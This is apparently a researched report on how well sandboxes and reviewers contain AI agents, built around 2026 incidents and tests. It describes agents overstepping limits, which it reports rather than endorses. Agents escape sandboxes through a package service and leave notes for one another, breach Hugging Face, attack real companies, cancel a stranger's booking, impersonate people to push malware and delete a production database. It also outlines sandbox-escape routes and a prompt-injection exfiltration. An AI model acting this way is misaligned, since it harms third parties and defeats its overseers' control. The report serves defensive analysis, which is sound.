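Claude Code's auto mode has a second model review the agent's riskier actions before they run. Anthropic designed it for situations where no environmental defence is available. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic tried including the explanations and the results of tool calls, the reviewer did worse.

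The success of Claude Code's auto mode varies widely from test to test. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) adds larger trials to the original ones, and Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* covers a test with deliberately ambiguous requests.

| What auto mode faced | Share blocked | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted | 83% | Anthropic |
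| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 94% | Anthropic |
| A dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions | 89% | Anthropic |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after improvements | 93% | Anthropic |
| The models' actions in three of Anthropic's incidents, replayed | 66%, 55% and 7% | Anthropic |
| 128 ambiguous scenarios in running software systems | 19% | Machine Heart |

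The 83% comes from so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 70% and 90%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the reviewer identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for permission. The 7% probably has a different cause, since the attack looked like an ordinary security exercise and auto mode is instructed not to block those.

The case for auto mode is strongest when the alternative is a person clicking through prompts. In the trial with 1,053 sessions, paid testers who saw the same dangerous commands stopped only 13.6% of them, and the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real developers, but Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts.

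Auto mode does much worse against a determined attacker. In August 2026 the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack on it that he says works 80% of the time. *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* (Willison, 2026) describes how, in a few runs, Claude noticed the compromise and tried to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command that would have stopped it. So an extra layer can make things worse, and multiplying failure rates doesn't account for that.

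Rehberger's 80% and Anthropic's 83% are compatible because they measure different things. Anthropic measured how often the reviewer stops an agent that has gone too far on its own, while Rehberger looked for a case that the reviewer misses and then repeated it. Willison agrees with Rehberger that anyone who might attract an attacker should run agents in a sandbox with restricted network access. Anthropic appears to accept this. According to Crosley's *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary*, it told Rehberger that auto mode is a best-effort convenience and that the real boundary is operating-system isolation and egress control.

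### Is containment impossible in principle?

Some researchers have argued that nobody could guarantee the containment of a very capable system, however good the engineering. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2016), in *Superintelligence cannot be contained*, base their argument on the halting problem. Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every possible program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. The argument then runs as follows:

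1. Suppose a checker could determine, for every program, whether it will harm people.
2. Take any program T, and write a new program that runs T in isolation and then does something harmful.
3. The new program does harm only if T stops, because otherwise it never reaches the harmful step.
4. The checker's verdict on the new program would therefore reveal whether T stops. Turing proved that no program can do this for every T, so the checker cannot exist.

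Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, gives the example of a program that searches for an even number greater than 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and opens a safe if it finds one. The program is harmless only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open problem when Pérez-Acle wrote in November 2026.

The proof is sound, but a sandbox doesn't need such a checker. If the program has no access to the safe, the owner doesn't need to know whether the program will ever try to open it. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable only if a control strategy stops it when there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A sandbox doesn't meet the second half of that definition, because it also blocks many harmless actions. The proof rules out a control strategy that stops every harmful program and lets every harmless one run.

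McCann (2026) makes a similar reply about agents in *The Two Boundaries*. Code can easily check whether a single requested action has the required permission, as the refund tool does, without predicting what the program will do next. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that a fixed gate in front of an agent's tools can enforce only the kind of policy that Schneider's monitors can, and only if the gate can determine which sequences of actions are still acceptable.

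Pérez-Acle's experiments give some idea of how many harmless programs a cautious gatekeeper would reject. One simple rule admits only programs that contain no forbidden operation. On very small artificial machines it never admitted a harmful one, but the share of harmless machines it admitted fell from 71.9% to 47.3% as the machines grew from three internal states to five. In a separate experiment with 2.2 million random programs, running each one for 128 steps exposed every unsafe program whose status Pérez-Acle could establish. The hard cases are mostly programs written to defeat the checker, and a capable model trying to escape the sandbox could write one.

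The computability argument gives no reason to trust the model instead, because it applies to models too. In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use the same reasoning to conclude that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary model meets a given standard of behaviour. They propose instead to build a guarantee that the standard is met into the system's architecture from the start.

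Restricting actions does not help with errors like the wrong dose. Where it could help, its effectiveness depends heavily on how hard real sandboxes are to escape.

### Strong models or weak sandboxes?

The security researcher Thomas Ptacek thinks people drew the wrong lesson from OpenAI's incident. He said an open model from 2025 with a penetration-testing harness could probably make the same kind of escape and break into most networks. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," he said, in a remark Willison (2026) quoted the day after OpenAI disclosed the incident.

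If he is right, the first thing to fix is the sandbox. *Agent Sandboxing*, by the agent software company OpenHands, recommends giving an agent no outbound network path, even through a proxy. The agent would install software from an internal store that holds only the packages it needs. OpenAI's package service was internal too, but agents could exploit it to reach the internet.

Some facts in OpenAI's report support Ptacek. Many workloads shared one credential for the package service. When a monitoring tool raised an alert in late June, on-call staff decided the test could continue. Agents later took over one machine through a kernel flaw that was already public. But the agents also found flaws in the package service that its maker had not known about, which is harder to blame on careless setup. The Stack concluded from OpenAI's early disclosures that the company's sandbox design was not the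 problem. iximiuz Labs' *Thoughts on OpenAI's accidental attack against Hugging Face* blames both the containers, which are weak because kernels have flaws, and the agents, which have become surprisingly good at combining several flaws into one attack route.

Ptacek's claim about older models is a guess, made before OpenAI published its technical report. Somebody could test it by running a 2025 model, with the best available harness, against a copy of the original environment. If the model escaped, that would show that OpenAI's defences were weaker than people assumed. It would also suggest that many other companies, few of which have OpenAI's security staff, already depend on their models not trying to escape their sandboxes.

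## Do sandboxes hold when the model inside looks for a way out?

A sandbox depends on a kernel, a network filter, its settings, outside programs that read what the agent writes, and often a hypervisor. Each of these failed at least once in 2026, in planned tests or by accident. Ptacek's objection that OpenAI's sandbox was weak fits some of these failures better than others, because an operator can quickly correct a wrong setting but can't fix an undiscovered kernel flaw.

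### Containers with a hole left in them

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes SandboxEscapeBench, a benchmark from the University of Oxford and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model gets a command line in a container, which runs inside a virtual machine that serves as a second sandbox. The virtual machine's file system holds a short secret text. A model that reads the text has escaped the container but is still inside the virtual machine, so the researchers' own computers stay safe.

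The researchers built a flaw with a known exploit into each of the 18 tasks. Eight tasks involve the software that runs containers, six involve the kernel, and four involve Kubernetes, a system for managing many containers. In the prompt, the researchers tell the model that it is in a container and should get out, but not which flaw to look for.

Experts rated the tasks from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need. Tasks at levels 1 and 2 take a professional less than half an hour and mostly involve bad settings, such as a container with far too many privileges. Large models usually solved these. At level 3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 each succeeded in 40% of attempts, and in the original tests no model solved anything at levels 4 and 5. Newer models did much better:

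| Model | Tokens allowed per attempt | Successful attempts, all levels |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 2.5 million | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 18% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 27% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 49% |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 50% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 66% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 67% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 84% |

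The last four percentages follow from the failure counts Marchand and colleagues report, assuming five attempts at each task. They write that Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, saturates the benchmark because it solved every task at least once. In each of its 14 failed attempts, the sandbox had stopped responding after the model's attack. Part of the improvement comes from the larger token budget, since success in the original tests rose steadily with the number of tokens. Even the smaller budget was enough for many escapes, at around a dollar per attempt.

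The scores also depend on whether a model keeps trying. GPT-5.2 stopped before using its full budget in 92% of its failures, and almost half of its attempts included text resembling a refusal, often a question about whether anyone had authorised the task. Claude Opus 4.5 never stopped early. GPT-5.2's score may therefore understate what it could do if it kept trying to escape.

These results don't show how likely a model is to escape from an up-to-date, correctly configured container, because none of the 18 tasks uses one. Nobody was monitoring the containers either, whereas a company might notice an attack and stop it. But while the researchers were developing the benchmark, models found four unplanned ways to reach the secret text, including through default login details for the virtual machine. If specialists who mean to leave one hole in a sandbox leave others by accident, ordinary software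 teams probably leave some too.

### A virtual machine on an ordinary computer

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a virtual machine as the bare minimum, with a container inside it. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes a test in which an engineer at the software security company told OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine and read a file on the host computer. After each success, the engineer closed the holes and let the agent try again.

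| State of the host computer | Flaws the agent used | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel lacked a recent fix | One, public for a few weeks | The host crashed after about an hour |
| Every update that its Linux version offered | Two in a networking library, both already known to its developers | Escape |
| Newest versions of the virtual machine software and the library | Three that nobody had known about, and one fixed only in newer kernels | Escape |

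Trail of Bits counts three escapes, although the first attempt ended in a crash. The engineer expected the agent would have made that exploit work with a little more time.

Some features of the setup helped the agent. The engineer started it outside the virtual machine so that it could carry on after a crash, which probably made it easier for the agent to learn about the host. The host ran an older version of Linux, which gets some fixes late or not at all. The engineer had also switched off the kernel's protections against processor flaws, though the agent's attempt to use this was too unreliable to help. An agent confined inside a better-maintained machine would have a harder job, but the same unknown flaws would still be there because they were in current software.

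The engineer then gave the agent a virtual machine run by Firecracker, a hypervisor with few features, designed for security. The agent crashed the host through kernel flaws but did not escape. Trail of Bits cautions that it might have escaped with more time, and a single trial can't show how much longer Firecracker would last. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes the test and concludes "It won't work", but leaves out the Firecracker result. The evidence supports that conclusion for an ordinary virtual machine that offers a capable agent many features to attack.

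Firecracker has since faced a harder test. The cloud company Vercel (2026) offered a pool of $1 million for breaking its sandbox, and paid only for attacks demonstrated live. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported that the sandbox runs code in Firecracker virtual machines, and that a researcher had found a flaw in KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines. In *PwnEscape*, the researcher, Yibelo, instead places the flaw in the kernel's networking code, where it could let an attacker escape from a virtual machine to its host. A small hypervisor gives an attacker less code to attack, but it still relies on the large kernel underneath.

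### One open route at OpenAI

In both tests, the model was told to escape, but nobody at OpenAI gave its agents that instruction. Their containers had no direct internet access, but the agents needed software packages, so the company ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package service made by JFrog. This was a permitted channel, a route out of the sandbox that the builders leave open because the task needs it.

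The trouble began with tasks the agents could not do. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 8 May 2026 an agent in training had to fill in a spreadsheet using Google Drive files it could not open. It tried to get online through Artifactory, failed, and left a file behind. Four days later, another agent was missing a protein database. It reasoned that other agents might have the file and left a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found notes like this one and added their own. They didn't have to exploit anything, because their shared password let them write to the service.

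By 26 May, agents had reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, partly by using the notes. The notes weaken any estimate that treats runs as independent attempts, because if one run in a thousand finds a way out and writes it down, the others no longer have to find it themselves.

OpenAI's staff had several warnings:

- **Around 26 May.** An internal team saw an agent using the notes and reaching the internet without permission.
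- **27 June.** A monitoring tool reported a scan of the research network, a day after agents had gained administrator rights over Artifactory. The staff on call worked out that agents in a hacking test were using Artifactory as a message board and as a stepping stone into the network, but advised that the test could go on.
- **4 and 5 July.** The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down. Responders found an administrator account that did not belong there, took the service offline, and blocked the routes that the agents had used.

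OpenAI rebuilt Artifactory without the shared password and reported the flaw to JFrog. But the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realise how significant the notes were, and the tests resumed on 7 July.

Shortly after midnight on 8 July, less than two days after the rebuilt service came online, agents got back on the internet through another previously unknown flaw in Artifactory. They soon had a new way to leave notes. The next day, two agents separately took control of the virtual machine around their container. One then tried to connect to the internet directly. OpenAI's network controls blocked it, but it got out through Artifactory, which it was allowed to access.

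The agents were looking for answers to the test, and guessed that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, might have them. They found 14 of its users' credentials in a public dataset. Between 11 and 13 July, they used these credentials and flaws in Hugging Face's own systems to run commands on 41 of the workers that process its datasets. They also copied four private code repositories. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling one worker to having administrator rights over several groups of machines. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release did most of this, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that customers use, also took part.

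Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity around Artifactory on 19 July, and on 20 July its staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation, so the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public on 21 July, eight weeks after its agents first used Artifactory to reach the internet.

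OpenAI's responders deleted 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. The company removed Artifactory from the research environment, moved all such work into small virtual machines, and at first blocked every outgoing connection. It is also expanding its use of monitors that read models' reasoning. It estimates that the current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach at Hugging Face, but it made that estimate with hindsight, and the alert in June had not stopped the test. A more promising change is that staff are now expected to pause the work after an alert unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

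GitLab (2026), a developer software company, warns that any system that runs code behind a list of approved addresses has the same structure, including the servers that build and test a company's programs. The internal package store that OpenHands recommends would be safer without its own outside connection, because a flaw in it would then give an agent control of the store but no route to the internet. Read-only access would also make it much harder for agents to leave notes for each other in the store.

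This behaviour also occurs outside hacking tests. According to an OpenAI statement relayed in *An OpenAI Model Spent an Hour Finding a Sandbox Flaw* (Schmalbach, 2026), an internal model searched for a flaw in its sandbox so that it could post a proposed code change publicly on GitHub.

### A connection nobody had closed

OpenAI's announcement led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July and the next day found three incidents among 141,006 runs, according to its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In each test, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a secret text. According to the prompt, the model had no internet access, but the connection was open because Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had misunderstood each other. Anthropic later found a fourth incident with the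 same cause.

| Model | What it did |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional one, and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful package in the public store for Python software, then used credentials from one of the 15 real systems that installed it |
| An internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets, broke into one company's application, and stopped once it concluded that the company was real |
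| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |

No model had to defeat a sandbox to do any of this. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* concludes that the cause "was not a model deciding to break out", which is true of how the models got online but doesn't explain why Opus 4.7 continued in all four runs after recognising that its target was a real system. In July Anthropic considered the incidents more an operational failure than a fault in the models, but it has since taken a harsher view because of the models' biased reasoning.

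The attacks used basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, so a much less capable model could have done similar damage over the same connection. A simple check before each test, trying to reach an outside address from every machine the model could use, would probably have prevented the attacks. That check would have missed the problem at OpenAI, where direct connections were blocked as intended but the model could get out through another service.

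The mistakes also went undetected for a long time. The earliest of the first three incidents dates from April, and the fourth happened in January but came to light only in August. The two affected organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not noticed anything. Anthropic's first search missed the fourth incident because the AI agent choosing which transcripts to examine overlooked a set of tests that also had internet access. For its second search, Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million transcripts for signs of an internet connection, such as web addresses, and had Claude read the 9.2 million with such signs. This search found no further cases as serious as these four. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) also mentions a separate incident at AISI, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

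### Files that other programs trust

A coding agent that can get another program to act for it may not need an open connection or a flaw in the sandbox to escape. *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* (Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel, 2026) presents seven findings from the security company Pillar about four coding tools: Cursor, OpenAI's Codex, and Google's Gemini CLI and Antigravity. In almost every case, the agent only had to write something that a trusted program outside the sandbox would later run or load.

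NVIDIA warns of this danger in an agent's own configuration files, but ordinary project files can pose it too. The agent must be able to change those files to be useful. Some of them contain instructions for building, testing or starting the project, and an editor may run these automatically with all the user's permissions.

Pillar groups its findings under four weaknesses:

- Antigravity's sandbox on Apple computers allowed everything that its makers had not thought to forbid, and they had missed some features of the operating system.
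- Several tools ran commands named in project files that the agent could edit.
- Codex let certain commands through because their names looked harmless, without checking the options that came with them.
- Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI let agents contact Docker's background service, which runs containers and has far more rights on the computer than the agents do.

Pillar sells a product that monitors this kind of handover, so it has an interest in making the problem look large. But its table lists fixes for all five findings that affected Cursor, Codex or Gemini CLI, which suggests that the makers took them seriously. Google gave the two Antigravity findings a lower priority because it considered them difficult to exploit. It reasoned that an attacker would first have to trick somebody or get them to trust a malicious project. That is a reasonable view of outside attackers, but it doesn't cover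 an agent that looks for a way around its limits, as OpenAI's agents did without anyone tricking them.

NVIDIA's rule that an agent must not edit its own configuration files would prevent only some of these cases, because others used the settings of the programming tools Python and Git. A virtual machine would not help if the agent's files ended up in a folder that programs on the host read. Cohen and colleagues recommend running those programs under the same restrictions as the agent where possible, and asking for approval whenever an agent creates or changes a file that can start something on the host. Developers who already approve nearly every request may not read these any more carefully, but the restrictions don't depend on their attention.

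### Approved addresses and stored keys

Network filters have a similar weakness, because they also rely on what other systems do. Vercel's *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* describes a firewall that checks where each request from the sandbox is going. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR showed that data could get past it. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the sandbox contacted only an approved server, but AIR could get that server to send the data to an unapproved address in a second request, which Vercel's filter never handled.

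AIR had no evidence that anyone had used the flaw, but could not rule it out. It said Vercel needed time because it was not yet clear how to fix the problem. A list of approved addresses is only as safe as the least secure server on it, and the owner of the sandbox usually doesn't control those servers. Shortening the list and keeping secrets out of the sandbox both reduce the risk.

But the software that holds those secrets can fail too. Docker's sandbox for coding agents also keeps a developer's keys outside. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) describes a flaw in how the sandbox handled approvals for add-ons. When a developer approved one, Docker recorded the sites it could contact but did not check them again on later runs. A malicious update could therefore redirect a request to an attacker's server, and Docker would attach the real key without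 showing this in the logs. The flaw affected keys for 13 services, including OpenAI, GitHub and Anthropic, and Docker fixed it on 30 November. Complete mediation should prevent this kind of failure.

Anthropic's sandbox software had an even simpler fault. Its documentation said that an empty list of allowed sites meant no network access, but the code treated an empty list as permission to contact any site. VPNCentral's *Claude Code sandbox bypass could expose credentials and source code* covers a later flaw in the same product's network limits, caused by a different checking error. It advises adding network controls outside the agent's own software, so that one coding error does not remove every network restriction.

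### Old parts and new parts

In May 2026, Anthropic's engineers wrote that the old, widely used components of their sandboxes had held, while the parts they had built themselves had flaws. The later cases are stronger evidence that custom-built parts have flaws than that older, widely used components hold.

| Part that failed | Cases |
|---|---|
| Proxies and other permitted services | OpenAI's package service, Vercel's network filter, Docker's handling of keys |
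| Settings | Anthropic's four incidents, the easier tasks in SandboxEscapeBench |
| Programs outside the sandbox | Most of Pillar's findings |
| Kernels | The Trail of Bits test, Yibelo's escape, one of the later takeovers at OpenAI |
| Hypervisors and their libraries | The Trail of Bits test, though Firecracker held |

Most of the failures in the first three rows are in software or settings created recently for a particular product or test. One exception is Artifactory, an established product that many companies use. But its makers designed it to distribute packages, and OpenAI was relying on it as part of a security boundary.

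Kernels and hypervisors have had decades of scrutiny, and they failed too. Anthropic made its observation before Trail of Bits and Yibelo published their results, so it may have been accurate at the time. Old components have survived past attackers, but most of those were people with limited time. In the Trail of Bits test, GPT-5.6-Cyber spent about 12 hours reading source code and abandoning one approach after another. Code that few people had the patience to study is less protective against an agent that will study all of it.

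The table can't show how often each part fails, because companies publish only the escapes they notice and nobody counts the sandboxes that hold. It does suggest that models take the easiest way out. Anthropic's models used a connection that was already open, and OpenAI's mostly used the package service. In the Trail of Bits test, the agent turned to unknown flaws only after the engineer had fixed the known ones. An operator should therefore start with the settings, the permitted services and the shared folders, because a stronger hypervisor alone would leave these easier routes open.

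These risks are much smaller for the shop's support assistant. It can't run commands, so it has no direct way to attack a kernel or edit a project file. It is mainly exposed to the problems in the first two rows of the table, such as a refund tool that accepts a request it should reject or a database key with too many rights.

### What a proof could rule out

Testing can find flaws in a kernel but can't show that none remain. Formal verification can come closer. Engineers write an exact specification of what a program must do and prove mathematically that the code meets it, with a computer checking every step. The developers of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, completed such a proof in 2009 for about 8,700 lines of code. They and others later proved that the kernel keeps programs from reading or changing each other's data unless its configuration allows it. These proofs come close to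 meeting Anderson's third requirement for a checkpoint.

A proof of this kind doesn't depend on the attacker's skill. If it shows that the code has no flaw of a given type, it stays valid after every model upgrade, as long as its assumptions hold. The seL4 proofs assume, among other things, that the hardware works as its makers describe. The proofs about data also don't cover signals sent through timing, one of Lampson's covert channels.

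Verified isolation would have changed some of the 2026 cases greatly and others not at all. If the kernel and hypervisor in the Trail of Bits test had been formally verified, the agent could not have used the kinds of flaws that the proof rules out. It would have had to look for a fault in the hardware, the settings or some unverified program. A verified kernel would have kept agents inside their containers at OpenAI, but they could still have reached the internet through Artifactory. Verification would have made no difference at Anthropic, because a verified system still applies a wrong setting as written.

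The most useful targets for new proofs may therefore be the small custom parts, such as the code that checks an address against a list or decides when to attach a key. That code is far shorter than a kernel, and its specification could include the rule that an empty list allows nothing. Linux would be much harder to verify because it has tens of millions of lines of code and changes every week. A company that wants verified isolation soon would probably have to run its agents on a smaller system and give up some of the tools that make them useful.

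## How much harm passes through access that the sandbox allows?

Even a formally verified sandbox with perfect settings must let an agent use the addresses, folders and passwords that its task requires, and the agent can do harm with those without escaping the sandbox. Nobody knows how often this happens. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, has counted 44 cases of agents going against their users' wishes, escaping from tests or fabricating results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. That total mixes escapes with misuse of granted access, and calculating a rate would also require a count of the runs that went well. Individual cases are more useful because investigators can work out which measure would have stopped the harm in each one.

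### An approved address

In January 2026, the security company PromptArmor showed that an attacker could steal files from users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office workers. By default, Cowork could contact only a fixed list of sites, including Anthropic's own (Willison, 2026). Cowork can't work without access to Anthropic's site, because it has to reach Claude.

PromptArmor's attack began with a file that contained hidden instructions and a key to the attacker's Anthropic account. If a user put the file in the folder they shared with Cowork, Claude followed the instructions and uploaded the user's other files to that account. The proxy let the files through because the destination was on its list of allowed addresses. Anthropic later wrote, "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated." *Anthropic Claude Vulnerability Exposes Cowork AI to Data Exfiltration via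 Prompt Injection* (Apostol, 2026) traces the weakness to an earlier Claude bug that Anthropic had left unfixed.

Anthropic's engineers now think of each entry on the list as a grant of every function behind that address. They had thought of the list as a filter on destinations, and the support shop could make the same mistake with its payment service. It approves the address so the assistant can issue refunds, but the same address may also let a caller export the customer list or change the bank account that receives the shop's income. The shop should therefore review the functions it allows as well as the addresses.

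Anthropic fixed the flaw with a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, which passes requests to Anthropic only if they carry the machine's own session token. It rejects a key that arrived in a file. This check has to run inside the machine because Anthropic's servers can't distinguish Cowork's requests from any other customer's. The fix limits authority, since the rule now covers whose account receives the files. But it protects only one address. If a company also approves a file-sharing service, it needs a similar check there, which it may not be able to build without the service's help.

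Data tracking could stop this kind of theft more generally. Text in an untrusted file caused the upload, and a system like FIDES blocks consequential actions with untrusted causes. But Cowork writes and runs its own code. Unless the system can follow data through that code, it has to treat every result as depending on everything the code could read, which would block a lot of ordinary office work.

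Anthropic writes that its model-layer defences couldn't have helped because there was nothing unusual to detect. That is convincing for the February exercise, in which an employee pasted in the harmful prompt, but less so here. Hidden instructions in a file are the standard form of prompt injection, and Anthropic trains its models to resist them. A more resistant model would have leaked files less often, though it couldn't have guaranteed that none would leak.

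The theft would also have been hard to notice. A company's security software can't see inside Cowork's virtual machine, so Anthropic lets administrators retrieve logs afterwards. But Anthropic warns that when injected text steers an agent into leaking data, the log contains only a successful, authorised request.

Even an agent with no other connection usually has to reach its model, and that connection can leak too. CoSAI describes tests of nine leading models in a hardened sandbox, where some agents reached outside sites through the model service's own web search and page retrieval. A builder can switch those functions off, or keep the agent outside the sandbox and run only its code inside, since the code doesn't need to contact the model.

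### A stranger's place on the waiting list

In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported on a man who had asked his AI assistant to book a sold-out gym class. According to Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026), the assistant found a flaw in the booking system and used it to book him into classes months beyond the normal limit. When he then asked it to move him up a waiting list, the assistant discovered that any customer could cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list.

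The assistant, OpenClaw running Claude Opus 4.6, told the man in a message Willison quotes that it had "tested this with the person in waitlist position #1" and that he had moved from fourth place to third. According to ASD (2026), Australia's cyber security agency, the man had not explicitly approved the removal and the assistant could not undo it.

A sandbox that only controlled which sites the assistant contacted could not have allowed the booking and prevented the cancellation, because both went to the gym's own system. CoSAI calls this a failure of authority rather than containment. Its grants of authority have four parts: principal, action, resource and condition. The early bookings broke a condition, the limit on how far ahead a customer may book, while the cancellation involved the wrong resource, a place that belonged to somebody else. The gym's server should have enforced both rules.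 Like Hardy's compiler, it had authority over everyone's data and used it for a customer entitled to much less.

The man could do little to prevent this. His assistant could have asked for his approval before cancelling anything, as ASD recommends, particularly for actions that may affect other people. But asking him to approve "cancel reservation 5512" would have helped only if he knew whose reservation it was. The assistant's software couldn't check that either unless the gym's system provided the owner's name.

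This problem is harder than the support shop's. The shop controls both its assistant and its order database, so it can add a missing check, but a personal assistant visits sites that its owner doesn't control. A missing check on one of those sites may also harm someone who has no connection with the assistant. People could already exploit the gym's flaw, but few customers look for missing checks in a booking system when they want a place in a class. Agents may look for them routinely, and ASD warns online services that agents might find and exploit flaws at speed and scale.

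Better training is the only measure that could have worked regardless of what the gym's server allowed. The model had detected that a check was missing and tested the flaw on a real person. Developers can train models to report such a flaw to the user and leave other people's bookings alone, though training would not guarantee this behaviour.

### Internet access on purpose

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gave agents far more access than the gym assistant had. Its *Incident Report* describes a test in July 2026 on two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where agents try to solve hacking challenges. AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems, but AISI gave them open internet access so that they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. It also switched off the developers' filters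 against hacking.

In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. AISI gives enough totals to work out how these were distributed:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

These runs do not show that Mythos 5 does this in about one run in five, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent and the runs were not independent. Another agent left public messages offering to work with others on the challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

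In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert harmful code into a public software project on GitHub. It seems to have mistaken the project for one connected to its task. It invented people to support the change and emailed the project's maintainers under false names. SC Media identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that a 24-year-old outsider, Sinan Can Demir, warned its maintainer about the malware. The agent then used a second account to discredit Demir. The maintainer refused the change, and AISI has found no real-world harm from any of the 19 actions.

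AISI stresses that no agent escaped or tried to. CoSAI nevertheless classes the incident as a containment failure, because the agent reached systems it should not have been able to reach. They agree on the facts, and CoSAI's label is defensible if containing an agent includes choosing the right boundary. AISI's sandbox protected AISI from the agents but did not protect people on the internet. At one point, a suspicious member of the public limited the damage by opening the agent's code in a sandbox. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets.

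A list of approved download sites would have blocked some actions, such as the emails and the use of an anonymity network. It might well have allowed the attempt on myNetwork, because GitHub is one of the main places to download hacking tools, and anyone who can reach the site can also propose changes to projects there. As with Cowork, approving the address would have granted more access than the task needed. Copying the tools to a read-only store with no outside connection would have prevented the attack, but made the setup somewhat less realistic.

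AISI could not have kept the agent off GitHub just by withholding passwords, because the agent created its own account, as any member of the public can. Limits on authority work when the owner of a resource decides who may use it, but public websites give some authority to everyone who signs up.

Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, thinks this incident and the ones at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had different causes but shared a failure to monitor the agents. "You just don't test without monitoring," he told Scientific American (*AI agents went rogue again*). The dates of this incident support his view. The activity began on 25 July, but AISI's general security monitoring didn't detect it until 28 July, after an agent had used the anonymity network. AISI stopped every run within an hour of the alert. Live monitoring of the runs could have allowed AISI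 to stop them days earlier, and it is now building a system to do this.

People disagree about how much the models are to blame. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell thinks the models did what people asked: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies that agents from several developers keep choosing unauthorised routes, even though the developers have enormous financial reasons to prevent it. AISI's evidence partly supports both views. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the challenge had no legitimate solution, which favours Mitchell's view. In others, the agent had everything it needed and still went beyond its task. AISI is unsure how far the agents understood that their targets were real.

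AISI had not told the agents to stay away from real people, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told. Adding that instruction takes one sentence, but other agents have done damage despite clear instructions.

### Deleting what the agent may change

In April 2026, a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and all the backups of PocketOS, which makes software for rental businesses. The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 in the editor Cursor. Chandler (2026) reports in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless asked to.

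The agent was supposed to fix a login problem in a test copy of the system. According to the founder, as reported by Claw Times, it found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete the data from Railway, the company that hosted it. The outage lasted 30 hours, according to OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). The founder began to rebuild the records from payments, calendars and emails, but Railway told Live Science (*'I violated every principle I was given'*) that it had since restored the data, so the outage was probably the main lasting damage.

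The token was valid, so Railway carried out the deletion. A token that worked only on the test copy would have prevented it, and so would a rule that kept the agent from reading files outside its task. Data tracking would not have helped, because no attacker was involved and no secret leaked.

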